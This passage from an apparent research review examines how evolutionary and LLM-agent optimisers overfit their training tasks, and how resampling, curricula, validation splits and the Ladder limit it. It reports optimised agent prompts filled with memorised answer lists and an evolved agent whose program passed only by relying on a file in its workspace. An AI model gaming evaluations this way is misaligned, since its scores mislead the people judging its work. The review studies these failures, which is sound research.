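In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues ran a broader check with GEPA, AHE and two other optimisers, HyperAgents and A-Evolve. HyperAgents can rewrite parts of its own search procedure, and A-Evolve turns observed behaviour into reusable guidance and code changes. They applied each optimiser to two scaffolds on each of two benchmarks, a simulated bank's customer service and Terminal-Bench 2, producing 16 evolved agents. The agents used GPT-5.4 and attempted every task eight times.

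The search used 50 training tasks and 19 or 20 validation tasks per benchmark, which left 27 banking tasks and 20 terminal tasks for the test. On the test tasks, the average success rate rose for 10 of the 16 agents. The paper reports how much each group of tasks contributed to the overall change. Dividing by the size of the group gives the approximate change within it, averaged here over each optimiser's four agents:

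| Optimiser | Change on training tasks | Change on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.8 points | +5.1 points |
| HyperAgents | +5.5 points | +1.9 points |
| A-Evolve | −0.8 points | −0.4 points |
| GEPA | +0.6 points | −0.3 points |

Almost all of AHE's gains carried over to new tasks, compared with about a third of HyperAgents' gains. GEPA barely improved scores on the training tasks, so it had little gain to carry over. Its average also hides a large difference on the terminal tasks, where its test score rose by about 6 points with one scaffold and fell by about 7 with the other. With only 20 test tasks, different results on a few of them can produce changes that large.

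An agent's average score can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Each of the 16 agents solved some tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but failed completely on at least two that the original had sometimes solved. In one terminal task, the agent has to write a program that draws an image. The original agent succeeded in six of eight attempts, but one GEPA-optimised agent succeeded only once. In one failed attempt that the researchers examined, it submitted a program that relied on another file in its workspace, so the program matched the image there but failed in the isolated environment used for grading.

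The agents' gains mostly disappeared on other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested the banking agents on customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms, and the terminal agents on large software projects. The average success rate rose for 7 of the 16 agents and fell for the other 9, and the mean change was close to zero on both new benchmarks.

### Does a validation split filter out memorised answers?

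In principle, a validation split should filter out memorised content, because the answer to a training question doesn't help with a different validation question. A prompt that improved only by storing answers would gain nothing on validation and score below a prompt with general advice.

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning on maths problems. During training, the system identifies hard problems, defined as those the model solves in at most one of six attempts. GEPA then writes prompts to help with these problems, and the system selects prompts by their results on a separate development split. GEPA received 300 validation examples, more than twelve times as many as Lumer and colleagues gave it.

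The training method rewards the model for solutions it finds with a prompt's help, but updates its weights as if it had seen only the original problem, so the final model needs no special prompt. After training on 5,000 problems, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% on six held-out maths benchmarks, against 54.9% for GRPO with an equal number of attempts. This is good evidence for the training method, but little evidence about whether the prompts themselves would work on new problems, because the tested model didn't use them. The training also skips words whose probability changes drastically when the prompt is removed, which might block some copied answers even if the validation split misses them.

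The deep-research agent is a counterexample to the filtering argument. Its validation tasks shared no topics with its training tasks, yet GEPA still selected prompts that were nearly half answer lists. Validation scores the whole prompt, so a useless list survives if it comes with a useful rule. In that run, memorised content appeared in the first accepted edit and grew along with the validation score. GEPA rejected a later candidate whose search prompt was 72% memorised, but that candidate's validation score was only 0.069 below the winner's, or about one standard error.

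Selecting on validation scores didn't guarantee transfer in the other comparisons either. Chen and colleagues chose scaffolds by their validation results, and Meta-Harness still gained nothing on the held-out knowledge work. In *Beneath the Surface*, AHE and HyperAgents, which used training scores in their searches, transferred better than A-Evolve and GEPA, which used validation scores. The four methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that using validation scores harmed transfer.

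A change that passes validation on a few tasks may not improve the agent, even on those tasks. A-Evolve accepts a change only if the new agent beats its parent on the validation tasks. On Terminal-Bench, it compared them using a single attempt at each of 19 tasks. With one scaffold, the accepted agent later averaged about 5 points below the original on those same tasks over eight attempts, so its earlier improvement was probably luck.

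With enough separate validation tasks, a prompt that contains only memorised answers should rarely be selected. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* describes no such tasks, and GEPA apparently used the same 12 tasks to draw lessons for its prompt and to score it.

### Why some gains carry over

The research agent's tasks have more in common with each other than the terminal agents' tasks do. Every research task rewards the same citation habits, so a rule learned from one report applies to all the others. The Terminal-Bench tasks range from web servers to cryptography, so a lesson from one may be useless in another, and an easy way to store such a lesson is to name the task it applies to. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suspect that closely related tasks could make overfitting worse, because an optimiser could find shortcuts that work across a whole domain. Those shortcuts would also work on held-out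 tasks from that domain, so testing on them would not expose the overfitting.

Whether an edit carries over seems to depend more on its content than on whether it changes prompts or code, since both kinds had mixed results. GEPA's prompt edits transferred in the research agent but apparently not in the Terminal-Bench agent. Meta-Harness's code edits did well on new terminal tasks but gained nothing on Qwen3.5's held-out knowledge work. The edits that carried over most clearly added behaviour that is useful on almost any task of the same kind, such as checking a source before citing it or handling malformed commands properly.

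The amount of testing also differed. Positive transfer in the research agent was measured on 500 tasks in each of three runs, while negative transfer for GEPA on Terminal-Bench was measured on 20 attempts. In all three comparisons of optimisers, the researchers' own method ranked first (*Beneath the Surface* goes on to propose one based on its findings). The rankings are therefore less certain than the basic result that a gain on the search tasks can transfer fully, partly or not at all.

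## Does changing the conditions during the search prevent the failure?

*Resampling* draws new training conditions during the search, sometimes in every generation, instead of keeping one fixed set. This largely stops policies from specialising in individual conditions, because the optimiser can't tailor a policy to conditions it hasn't drawn yet. But policies can still specialise in whatever all the draws have in common, and the scores become noisier.

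In the example of the five coloured mazes, the policy with stored routes won only because the search kept using the same five layouts. If the search draws new layouts in the same colours every generation, the wall-follower wins by 95% to 20%. When conditions are drawn after a policy already exists, the policy's expected score on them equals its true score. The leader of each generation is still ahead partly by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the next draw.

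A search can also average a policy's scores over several generations. With ten new conditions in each of ten generations, the policy is tested on 100 conditions. In the earlier table of 1,000 policies, this raises the share of a leader's advantage that is real from 9% to 50%. Running the policy ten times on the same ten conditions would leave the share at 9%.

Resampling varies only the conditions the experimenter has chosen to vary. Redrawing conditions did not prepare the ball-collecting robots of Pinville and colleagues for a larger arena, because arena size was not one of the conditions redrawn.

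### Easy draws and lucky survivors

If each policy gets its own random conditions, some policies will get easier ones. Suppose scores in a game vary with a standard deviation of 30 points because some levels are easier for every policy, and with a separate standard deviation of 10 points because some policies suit particular levels. Policy A's true average is 5 points higher than policy B's, and each plays ten levels. If their levels are drawn separately, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2 × (30² + 10²)/10 = 200, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. Policy B therefore gets the higher average score 36% of the time.

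If both policies play the same ten levels, the shared difficulty cancels out. The variance falls to 2 × 10²/10 = 20, and the worse policy wins only 13% of the time. A search can therefore avoid much of the noise by drawing new conditions for each generation and testing every policy in that generation on the same ones.

Lucky scores can also keep out better policies if policies that survive from one generation to the next keep their old scores. Suppose a search tries 10,000 policies during a run, all with a true score of 50, and the scores have a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will be about 69. If that policy keeps its score, a new policy with a true score of 55 has only about one chance in 500 of beating it. To avoid this, the search has to score survivors again on each new set of conditions, which takes more computing time.

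Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019), in *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, recommend both precautions. They also warn that the highest-scoring policy in a run has typically met favourable conditions, so they test the best policy of each generation on a separate, fixed set of conditions. *Learning and evolution* similarly evolves controllers from random starting states, then evaluates them on eight fixed ones to distinguish effective controllers from lucky ones.

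### One changing test case

Some searches tolerate a lot of noise. Langdon (2010), in *A Many Threaded CUDA Interpreter for Genetic Programming*, evolved programs for the *multiplexer* problem. In its 20-input version, four inputs form an address that selects which of the other 16 the program must output. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are 1,048,576 possible combinations.

Langdon's population contained 262,144 programs built from simple logical operations. To choose a parent, the search picked four programs, ran them all on the same 2,048 random input combinations and took the best. Each tournament used a new sample. After 423 generations the search found a program that was correct on all 1,048,576 combinations, although each tournament had tested only 0.2% of them. In a 37-input version, samples of 8,192 were enough to find a program that was correct on all 137 billion combinations. The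 true scores of these programs are known exactly, which is rare.

Langdon first tried to make the tournaments fairer by adding test cases until a statistical test could identify the best of the four programs. This took more and more cases as the programs became more alike. It was also unnecessary, because good programs evolved with a fixed number of cases even though luck decided some tournaments. Langdon chose that number by doubling it until a run succeeded. Resampling was enough for this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that it was necessary, because no matching run kept the same sample throughout.

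Langdon (2011), in *Minimising Testing in Genetic Programming*, reported general solutions from as little as one training case, provided that the case changed during the search. A single case gives the search little information, since a program either passes or fails, and a program that always outputs 1 might pass a fixed case forever. If the case changes every generation, a perfect program still always passes, but one that is right on 99% of inputs has a 61% chance of passing 50 cases in a row, and one that is right on 90% has a 0.5% chance.

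This probably works so well because the multiplexer problem has perfect solutions, which can't lose a tournament to anything worse. Many tasks have no perfect solutions. In pole balancing, the best controller available may fail from a starting state that a weaker one can handle, so a search that tests one starting state at a time could discard the better controller.

### How often should the conditions change?

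Pagliuca and Nolfi tested resampling on a harder version of double pole balancing, in which the second pole is half as long as the first instead of a tenth as long. The controller receives no velocities, and the cart and both poles start in random positions with random speeds. Its score is the fraction of 1,000 time steps that it keeps the poles up and the cart on the track, averaged over the starts. As in the test with 625 starts, a perfect score is probably impossible.

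Each controller ran from 20 starts. In some runs these stayed fixed throughout, and in others they changed at intervals. The researchers tried five evolutionary algorithms, with the same number of trials for each and 40 runs per setting. The table gives the average score of the champions from 500 other starts:

| Algorithm | Starts never changed | Changed every 100 generations | Every 25 | Every 10 | Every generation |
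|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0.043 | 0.269 | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.151 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.510 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.567 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.166 |

Changing the starts helped every algorithm except NEAT, but by very different amounts. SSS is a simple method in which each controller produces one mutated copy and the better half of the population survives. With fixed starts, its champions kept the poles up for an average of 43 time steps. Changing the starts every ten generations raised this average to 335, while changing them every generation raised it only to 151.

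Pagliuca and Nolfi argue that changing conditions act like noise in the scores and weaken selection. Changing the starts less often gives the search time to make progress on one set before switching to the next. xNES and sNES did best when the starts changed every generation, while CMA-ES did best when they changed every 10 to 50 generations. All three maintain a probability distribution over controllers and keep shifting it towards those that score well, so they don't depend on individual survivors. This averages the effects of successive sets of starts, which may help explain why xNES and sNES did well with frequent changes, but it doesn't explain why CMA-ES did better with less frequent ones.

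The researchers used the same 500 starts to choose each run's champion and to report its score, so the scores are somewhat too high. But an average over 500 starts has a standard error of at most 0.022, and every column has the same bias, so the bias could hardly explain the large differences.

The number of starts per generation also mattered. With xNES and new starts every generation, the champions averaged 0.087 with one start per controller, 0.508 with ten, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. The average fell at 1,000 because the number of trials was fixed, so more starts per controller left fewer generations. A single changing start, the equivalent of Langdon's single changing case, did far worse than 20 fixed starts, so in this task changing the conditions could not make up for having too few at a time.

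The same paper evolved controllers for a racing simulator, using three starting points on the circuit that changed every 20 generations. The best one scored 5,078 metres on a distance measure that penalises leaving the track, against 4,659 for the best human-designed controller. But every start was on the same circuit, so the result doesn't show whether the evolved controller could drive on another.

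Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve instead recommends fixed random seeds together with held-out validation. With fixed seeds, a program gets the same score every time it runs, apart from effects such as timing noise, so the system can compare a new program with one it stored a hundred generations earlier. If the seeds changed, the system would have to run the stored programs again, which could take a lot of computation.

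The drawback of fixed seeds is that the search can keep adapting to them. Validation can reveal this, but it doesn't steer the search towards programs that generalise unless the results influence selection. A compromise is to keep the seeds fixed for a while, then change them and rescore all the stored programs. The pole-balancing results suggest that this can work at least as well as changing the seeds every generation, depending on the algorithm.

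### Overfitting to the level generator

A generator can make endless new levels for a game but still make only some kinds of level. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on a few human-designed levels and others on a newly generated level in every episode, then tested the agents on both human-designed and generated levels.

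One of their games is based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to find a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. The researchers had five human-designed levels, numbered 0 to 4, and a generator with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. The table shows average scores after 60 million training steps. The maximum is about 8.4 on the human-designed levels and 6.9 on the generated ones:

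| Training levels | Score on training levels | Other human-designed levels | New generated levels, difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.37 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 7.37 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| New level every episode, difficulty 1 | – | 1.50 | 3.56 |
| None (random actions) | – | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The agents trained on level 0 were nearly perfect there but worse than random play on the other four levels. Agents trained on generated levels generalized partly to new levels from the same generator, scoring 52% of the maximum, but scored only 18% on the human-designed levels.

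Level 4 allows a more direct comparison, because neither the agents trained on levels 0 to 3 nor those trained on generated levels had practised it. The first group averaged 1.91 and the second −0.62, which is worse than random play. On this level, training on four suitable levels worked better than training on an unlimited supply of slightly different ones. This result comes from only one level, so it may not be typical.

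The other games show how much the results depend on the level generator. In a version of *Frogger*, the most successful agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the human-designed ones. One human-designed level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced. The other four human-designed levels resembled some of the generated ones, and Justesen and colleagues could not explain why the agents failed there too. In *Solarfox*, where the player collects gems while dodging fireballs, the agent reached 63% of the maximum on generated levels and 62% on human-designed ones, but this result comes from a single training run.

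These agents had specialised to the generators that made their training levels. They could not have memorised the levels themselves, because the generators can make between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, depending on the difficulty. Testing on new levels from the same generator, as in CoinRun's experiment with unlimited levels, wouldn't reveal this specialisation.

### Choosing conditions by difficulty

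Drawing conditions at random wastes many trials, because a level that every policy passes or every policy fails gives the search no basis for preferring one policy to another. Several methods therefore choose conditions to suit the current policies.

Justesen and colleagues started the difficulty at 0, raised it by 0.01 whenever the agent won, and lowered it by 0.01 whenever the agent lost. If the agent wins a share w of its episodes, the average change per episode is 0.01 × (2w − 1), so the difficulty settles where the agent wins about half the time.

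This rule produced the 57% win rate in *Frogger*, where agents trained only on the hardest levels never won at that difficulty, presumably because they won too rarely during training to learn anything. The rule also gave slightly better results in *Zelda*. But an easy curriculum can also cause overfitting. In *Boulderdash*, agents got stuck at a difficulty of about 0.2 and never practised on hard levels. They scored 4.9 on the hardest generated levels, compared with 8.3 for agents trained on those levels from the beginning. In *Solarfox*, agents stayed close to their starting point and collected nearby gems, probably because easy levels put the gems there.

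*Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents* applies a similar idea to evolved controllers. The method uses the scores of recent generations to estimate how difficult each condition is, then chooses conditions of suitable difficulty for the next generations. Because the estimate depends on the current controllers, the method also finds conditions that expose their particular weaknesses.

*Coevolution* lets the conditions evolve as well as the policies. In the simplest version, a condition scores well if the current policies do badly on it. That can fill the training set with impossible conditions, such as a maze with no exit. POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses and walking agents together, avoids this by keeping a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also tests agents from one course on the others, in case a skill learned on one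 helps elsewhere.

Another solution is to choose conditions with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a condition and the agent's score. Suppose the conditions are three levels whose best possible scores are 0, 100 and 90, and the agent scores 0, 100 and 30. The regrets are 0, 0 and 60, so the third level is chosen because the agent can still improve there. The first level, which is impossible, and the second, which the agent has already mastered, are not chosen.

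The best possible score is usually unknown, so these methods need an estimate. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its score as the estimate. A third network designs levels where the second agent does well and the first does badly. If a level is impossible, both agents fail and the designer gets no reward. Prioritised level replay selects levels rather than designing them. It keeps returning to those where the agent's predictions of its own reward were most wrong, since the agent probably still has something to learn there.

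*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) later found that in practice the scores these methods use to pick levels followed the agent's success rate rather than its regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers got better results by picking levels the agent solved sometimes but not always, which is close to the aim of the simple difficulty rule.

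Training on hard conditions more often than they occur changes what the search optimises, even if difficulty is measured perfectly. Suppose 90% of real conditions are easy and 10% are hard. Policy X scores 90 on easy conditions and 40 on hard ones, so it averages 85 under real conditions. Policy Y scores 80 and 60, so it averages 78. If half the training conditions are hard, Y averages 70 in training and X averages 65, so the search prefers Y even though it is worse on average under real conditions. That may be the right choice if failures on hard conditions are especially serious.

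### Looking for instances where a rule fails

A search for hard conditions can also guide a language model that writes programs. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) did this for a rule that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The rule sends small demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. An analysis tool found traffic patterns where this rule did badly, and the researchers ran FunSearch with those patterns as test instances. On other hard patterns that the search had not used, the resulting rules had better worst-case performance than rules from ordinary FunSearch.

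Karimi and colleagues wanted to find new hard patterns for each improved rule, but their tool needs a mathematical model of the rule, and the language model couldn't supply one. The search therefore kept using patterns that were hard for the original rule, so the experiment shows the benefit of choosing better conditions rather than changing them.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, do renew the hard instances. In their bin-packing experiment, the search works as follows:

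1. A language model writes ten packing rules, and the system scores them on five training instances whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution.
2. The model combines and modifies the better rules, and the ten best survive.
3. Every five generations, a separate evolutionary search looks for a distribution of item sizes that makes the current best rule perform badly. It doesn't use the language model.
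4. The system adds the worst instance it finds to the training set and scores all ten rules again.

The search for hard instances describes each distribution with 18 numbers. Nine set the mixture of basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, and nine set the details of those shapes. To avoid absurd instances, RAISE limits how far a distribution may be from the nearest training instance. If p is the proposed distribution, b the nearest training instance and d the average difference between them, RAISE uses

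b + [ε / max(ε, d)] × (p − b).

With ε = 0.002, a proposal 0.008 away from the training instance keeps only a quarter of its difference from that instance. A proposal closer than 0.002 is unchanged.

In theory, RAISE looks for the rule with the best worst-case score. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that a single extreme instance could dominate the search, so they rank rules by their average over the growing training set. They then tested the rules on five other distributions. The results below are for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200:

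| Rule | Average excess bins |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.95% |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 4.78% |
| ReEvo | 3.79% |
| Best single rule from EoH-S | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.93% |

All four versions of RAISE beat the two systems that searched on the fixed training set. Across the twelve combinations of item number and bin size, RAISE averaged 1.95% excess bins, compared with 3.60% when the researchers switched off the search for hard instances and kept everything else the same. This is good evidence that the hard instances made the rules less specialised.

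RAISE's advantage over hand-designed rules is much less certain. Best Fit averaged 2.10% across the same twelve combinations, only slightly worse than RAISE. Liu and colleagues feature the version with ε = 0.002, which did best of the four versions on these test distributions, so its score may be partly luck. Two of the other three did worse than Best Fit. On job scheduling and vehicle routing, the differences between RAISE and Evolution of Heuristics were small, and RAISE was slightly behind in one of the five settings.

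The paper also reports that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times under a change of distribution. That figure appears to compare Evolution of Heuristics (5.303%) with RAISE (0.273%) on one distribution, not one method before and after the change. Best Fit scored 0.300% on the same distribution.

When the researchers removed the step that pulls instances back towards the training set, the average rose to 5.96%, which is worse than with no hard instances. This fits the worry about extreme conditions. But another version, which apparently also let instances move away freely, averaged 2.01%. Because the two changes are so similar, some of the difference between their results may be due to chance.

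### A benchmark that gets harder

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the tasks as their agents improved. Lean is a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold that writes proofs, sends them to Lean and tries to repair the errors. It can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the part of the system that checks its proofs.

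The benchmark has 76 tasks at three levels: simple exercises, competition problems from a collection called miniF2F, and harder problems from the Putnam competition. At the start, the original agent solved 28 of the 76. After each generation, the system updates the benchmark in five steps:

1. It checks whether the best agent, the champion, has solved more than 30% of the tasks. If not, the benchmark stays the same.
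2. It retires up to six tasks that every agent in that generation solved, beginning with the easiest.
3. It replaces each retired task with one from the next level if the champion has solved at least 70% of the tasks at the current level. Otherwise the replacement comes from the same level.
4. Among the available replacements, it prefers areas of mathematics where the agents have failed most often.
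5. It runs the champion on the new benchmark to measure how much harder the tasks have become.

The third step limits how quickly it adds competition problems, because each one replaces a solved exercise and so lowers the share of remaining exercises that the champion has solved. Suppose the champion has solved 20 of 27 exercises, or 74%, and the system retires six of them. The system replaces the first with a competition problem, which leaves 19 solved exercises out of 26, or 73%. After four such replacements, the champion has solved 16 of 23, just under 70%, so the system replaces the last two retired exercises with new exercises.

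The fifth step makes scores comparable between generations. If the champion solved 40% of the old tasks and solves 32% of the new ones, the system multiplies all scores on the new benchmark by 40/32 = 1.25. These factors compound, and the multiplier reached 3.17 by the end of the run. This figure may overstate the change in difficulty, because the champion's first score was the best of its generation and so probably included some luck. A second test would tend to give a lower score even if the tasks were equally hard.

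The researchers tested agents on 244 other miniF2F problems that never influenced the evolution. The original agent solved 12.7% of them, and the best agent after 15 generations solved 45.1%. A second run started from the same agent but kept the benchmark fixed, and the best agent tested from that run solved 32.0%.

The comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the changing benchmark but only two from the fixed one. If all eleven had been equally good, the best of nine would still have beaten the best of two by about three points on average, much less than the actual difference of 13 points. But agents differ in quality too, and testing more of them gives a better chance of finding a good one. The researchers also used the 244 problems to choose the strongest agent, so 45.1% is probably a little too high.

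A larger problem is that each benchmark had only one run. An agent from the second generation of the changing-benchmark run already solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, more than either agent from the fixed benchmark. The system could have replaced at most 12 of the 76 tasks by then. At least part of the lead may therefore come from a lucky early change to the agent rather than from the changing tasks.

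Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the fixed benchmark to weak selection rather than to overfitting in the usual sense. They argue that after the agents had mastered a stable subset of the tasks, new versions survived mainly by preserving or slightly improving their performance on the same problems, and selection didn't favor broader skills. In overfitting, the search still has a strong signal. When selection no longer favors improvement, an agent can have a low held-out score without having learned anything specific to its training tasks.

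If the agents had overfitted, their training scores should have kept rising while their held-out scores stayed flat or fell, whereas both should have levelled off together if training scores no longer separated better agents from worse ones. Testing agents from every generation of the fixed run on the held-out problems would help show which happened. The remedy depends on the cause, since new tasks of the same difficulty could reduce overfitting but wouldn't help agents that already solve every task at that level.

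### Evolution in changing environments

Biologists have also asked whether a natural population's evolutionary history can prepare it for an environment it has never faced. Natural selection can't favor traits for their future usefulness, but past environments may share a structure with future ones.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules toward goals that changed from time to time but were all built from the same set of smaller goals. For example, a circuit might first have to report whether inputs A and B differ *and* inputs C and D differ, and later whether A and B differ *or* C and D differ. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison can switch between these goals with a small change.

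Populations with this kind of history adapted quickly both to new combinations of the familiar smaller goals and to combinations that included a new one. The systematic structure of the changes mattered because it allowed evolution to produce parts that stayed useful.

The circuits needed further evolution to solve the new goals, though less of it, so this is a different kind of generalisation from that of a racing-car controller on a new track. Pagliuca and Nolfi make the same distinction between *robust* policies, which work in new conditions immediately, and populations that can adapt to new conditions quickly. A method that produces one doesn't necessarily produce the other. For example, keeping a population varied can speed up adaptation without making any individual policy more robust.

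Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, explicitly draw a comparison with overfitting. They simulated networks of genes that control how an organism develops, and selected them in a series of environments. A network can evolve to produce only the body forms that those environments favoured, or it can capture the regularities those forms share. In the second case, mutations are more likely to produce new forms that suit a new environment with the same regularities.

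Changing the environment during the search helped, as did noise and a pressure towards simpler networks, both of which machine-learning researchers use against overfitting. Changing the environment alone doesn't guarantee the more general solution, because a network with enough connections can store each past form separately. Noise makes such exact storage less useful, and a penalty on connections discourages it.

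## Can a validation set keep the search honest?

Resampling requires a supply of new conditions, but researchers often have only a fixed collection, such as a few hundred medical records. They can still hold part of it back, usually by splitting it into three sets. The search uses the training set to score and change policies. The researcher uses the validation set, which is not used to compute fitness, to decide when to stop or which policy to return. After all those decisions are final, the researcher uses the test set only to measure the returned policy.

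The test set has to be separate from the validation set because choosing candidates by validation score brings back the winner's curse. A drawback of holding conditions back is that the search can't learn from them.

### Three chances to overfit

In *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems*, Igel (2013) considers searches that evolve a classifier's design, such as which measurements it uses. A separate learning step then fits each classifier to examples. Here, each classifier is a policy and each example is a condition.

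The learning step can overfit the examples it trains on. Evolution can also overfit the examples used to compute fitness, even if no classifier ever trained on them, because it selects on the same examples in every generation. Igel points out that the learning step and evolution together form one large learning procedure, with both sets of examples as its training data. The choice of which classifier to return can also overfit the examples used to make it, but this overfitting should be milder because it involves a single decision and the researcher can limit the number of candidates.

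Igel tested this on an artificial problem with two classes and 500 measurements. Measurement i averages 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1, so the early measurements are informative and the late ones are nearly useless. The learning step estimates these averages from examples. Evolution selects which measurements to include, because the weak ones can add more estimation error than information.

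The problem is useful because the true error has an exact formula. If m is the list of true averages and m̂ the list of estimates, with zeros for the measurements left out, the true error is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds (m · m̂)/‖m̂‖.

The learning step used 1,000 examples, the fitness function used another 1,000, and 100 more were reserved for choosing the final classifier. Igel ran the search 100 times, each for 500 generations with 100 classifiers. Fitness kept improving, but the true error of the fittest classifier fell at first and then rose. After 50 to 100 generations, choosing the final classifier with the 100 reserved examples worked better than choosing by fitness, but only when the candidates were limited to the best classifier of each generation. Choosing from all the classifiers ever created was much worse at first, and later only about as good as choosing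 by fitness.

At most 500 of the roughly 50,000 classifiers were generation leaders. By the winner's curse formula, having 100 times as many candidates increases the overstatement by only about a third. The shortlist's larger benefit is therefore probably that its members had already done well on 1,000 fitness examples, so a lucky score on the last 100 could do less damage.

Igel also tried cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each classifier on every part after fitting it to the other four. This lowered the true error and delayed overfitting but didn't prevent it, because every generation reused the same examples. Drawing new fitness examples each generation did prevent it. With new examples, returning the fittest classifier worked better than choosing one with the 100 reserved examples, so a small validation set can make the final choice worse when the fitness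 is already reliable.

### Validation and small programs in genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas. Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, compared nine ways of using the training data on six data sets, with 96 runs each. The standard method uses all the training data both for fitness and for choosing the final program. A method called backwarding uses half for fitness and half for the final choice. Other methods compute fitness on a random subset that changes every generation. These are the median test errors on the four classification data sets:

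| Data set | Standard | Backwarding | One new example per generation | New subset of random size per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 32.6% | 32.7% | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| Cluster in cluster | 5.5% | 9.4% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| Half-kernel | 18.8% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Breast cancer | 7.6% | 8.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

The standard method was best or tied for best on all six data sets. Backwarding was significantly worse on two and tied on the other four. This surprised Žegklitz and Pošík, because earlier studies had favoured random subsets.

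The standard method had hardly overfitted on these four data sets, so the other methods had little to fix. On breast cancer, its median error was 6.5% in training and 7.6% on the test set. The search that used one example at a time had a training error of 31.8%, so it had underfitted. Langdon's single changing test case worked much better, but that search had a population 500 times as large and was solving a problem that has perfect solutions.

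Žegklitz and Pošík also added a validation set to each random-subset method. It made a significant difference only once, in predicting the area burned by forest fires. There, it lowered the random-size method's median test error from 6.4 to 4.8, but the standard method's error was still lower, at 2.1.

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, tested a validation set and *parsimony pressure*, a preference for the smaller of two programs with the same error. The validation set took a third of the training data. In each generation, the search tested on it only programs that no other program beat on both size and fitness error. The researchers ran the search 100 times on each of six classification data sets, with the validation set alone, with parsimony pressure alone, with both and with neither.

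Neither remedy made the programs noticeably more accurate. The average test error never changed by more than 1.3 percentage points, and it was slightly higher overall with a validation set than without one. But the programs became much smaller, which made them easier to understand and faster to run. With both remedies, the average size fell from 83 elements to 6.5 on a breast cancer data set and from 175 to 55 on a credit approval data set.

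The validation scores also underestimated the error on new data. On a set of radar signals, the chosen programs had an average error of 7.5% on the validation set and 11.3% on the test set. On spam email, the figures were 13.7% and 13.9%. Gagné and colleagues suspect that so many programs were scored on the validation set that some fitted it by chance. The set sizes support this, since the radar validation set had only about 100 examples and the spam one almost 1,400.

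### How a validation set wears out

The simplest way to overfit a validation set is to take the best of many scores on it. Combining the scores can reveal much more about the set, as Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate in *The Ladder*. They study machine learning competitions such as those on the website Kaggle. Competitors submit predictions for examples whose correct labels are hidden. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of these examples, and the rest determine the final ranking.

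Suppose each label is 0 or 1. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the problem:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the kept lists agree on.

With n examples on the public leaderboard, each kept list gets an average fraction of 0.5 + 0.4/√n of them right, which is barely better than chance. A majority vote among k/2 such lists combines their small advantages and raises the final score above 0.5 by roughly 0.22 × √(k/n), as long as k is well below n.

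With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the majority vote scores about 61%, while the best single list of the 1,000 would score about 52.6%. Both are right half the time on any other examples. Picking the best of k submissions inflates the score in proportion to √(ln k), while the majority vote inflates it in proportion to √k, so overfitting grows much faster when a submission can build on earlier scores. As in Gallego's bound, overfitting grows with the number of bits of feedback.

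### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information. Their method, the Ladder, has a step size η and handles each submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the best score released so far by more than η, it releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, it releases the old best score again.

A competitor whose submission falls short learns only that it did not clearly improve on the best score so far, so a list of the submissions that triggered a release, with the new scores, describes all the feedback. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each release must be at least one step (η) higher than the last, so there can be only about 1/η releases, however many submissions arrive. For k submissions, the list takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

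Blum and Hardt use this count to prove that, with a suitable η, the released score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. When every score is released in full, the attack can force an error of order √(k/n), which grows far faster with k. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log(k)/n).

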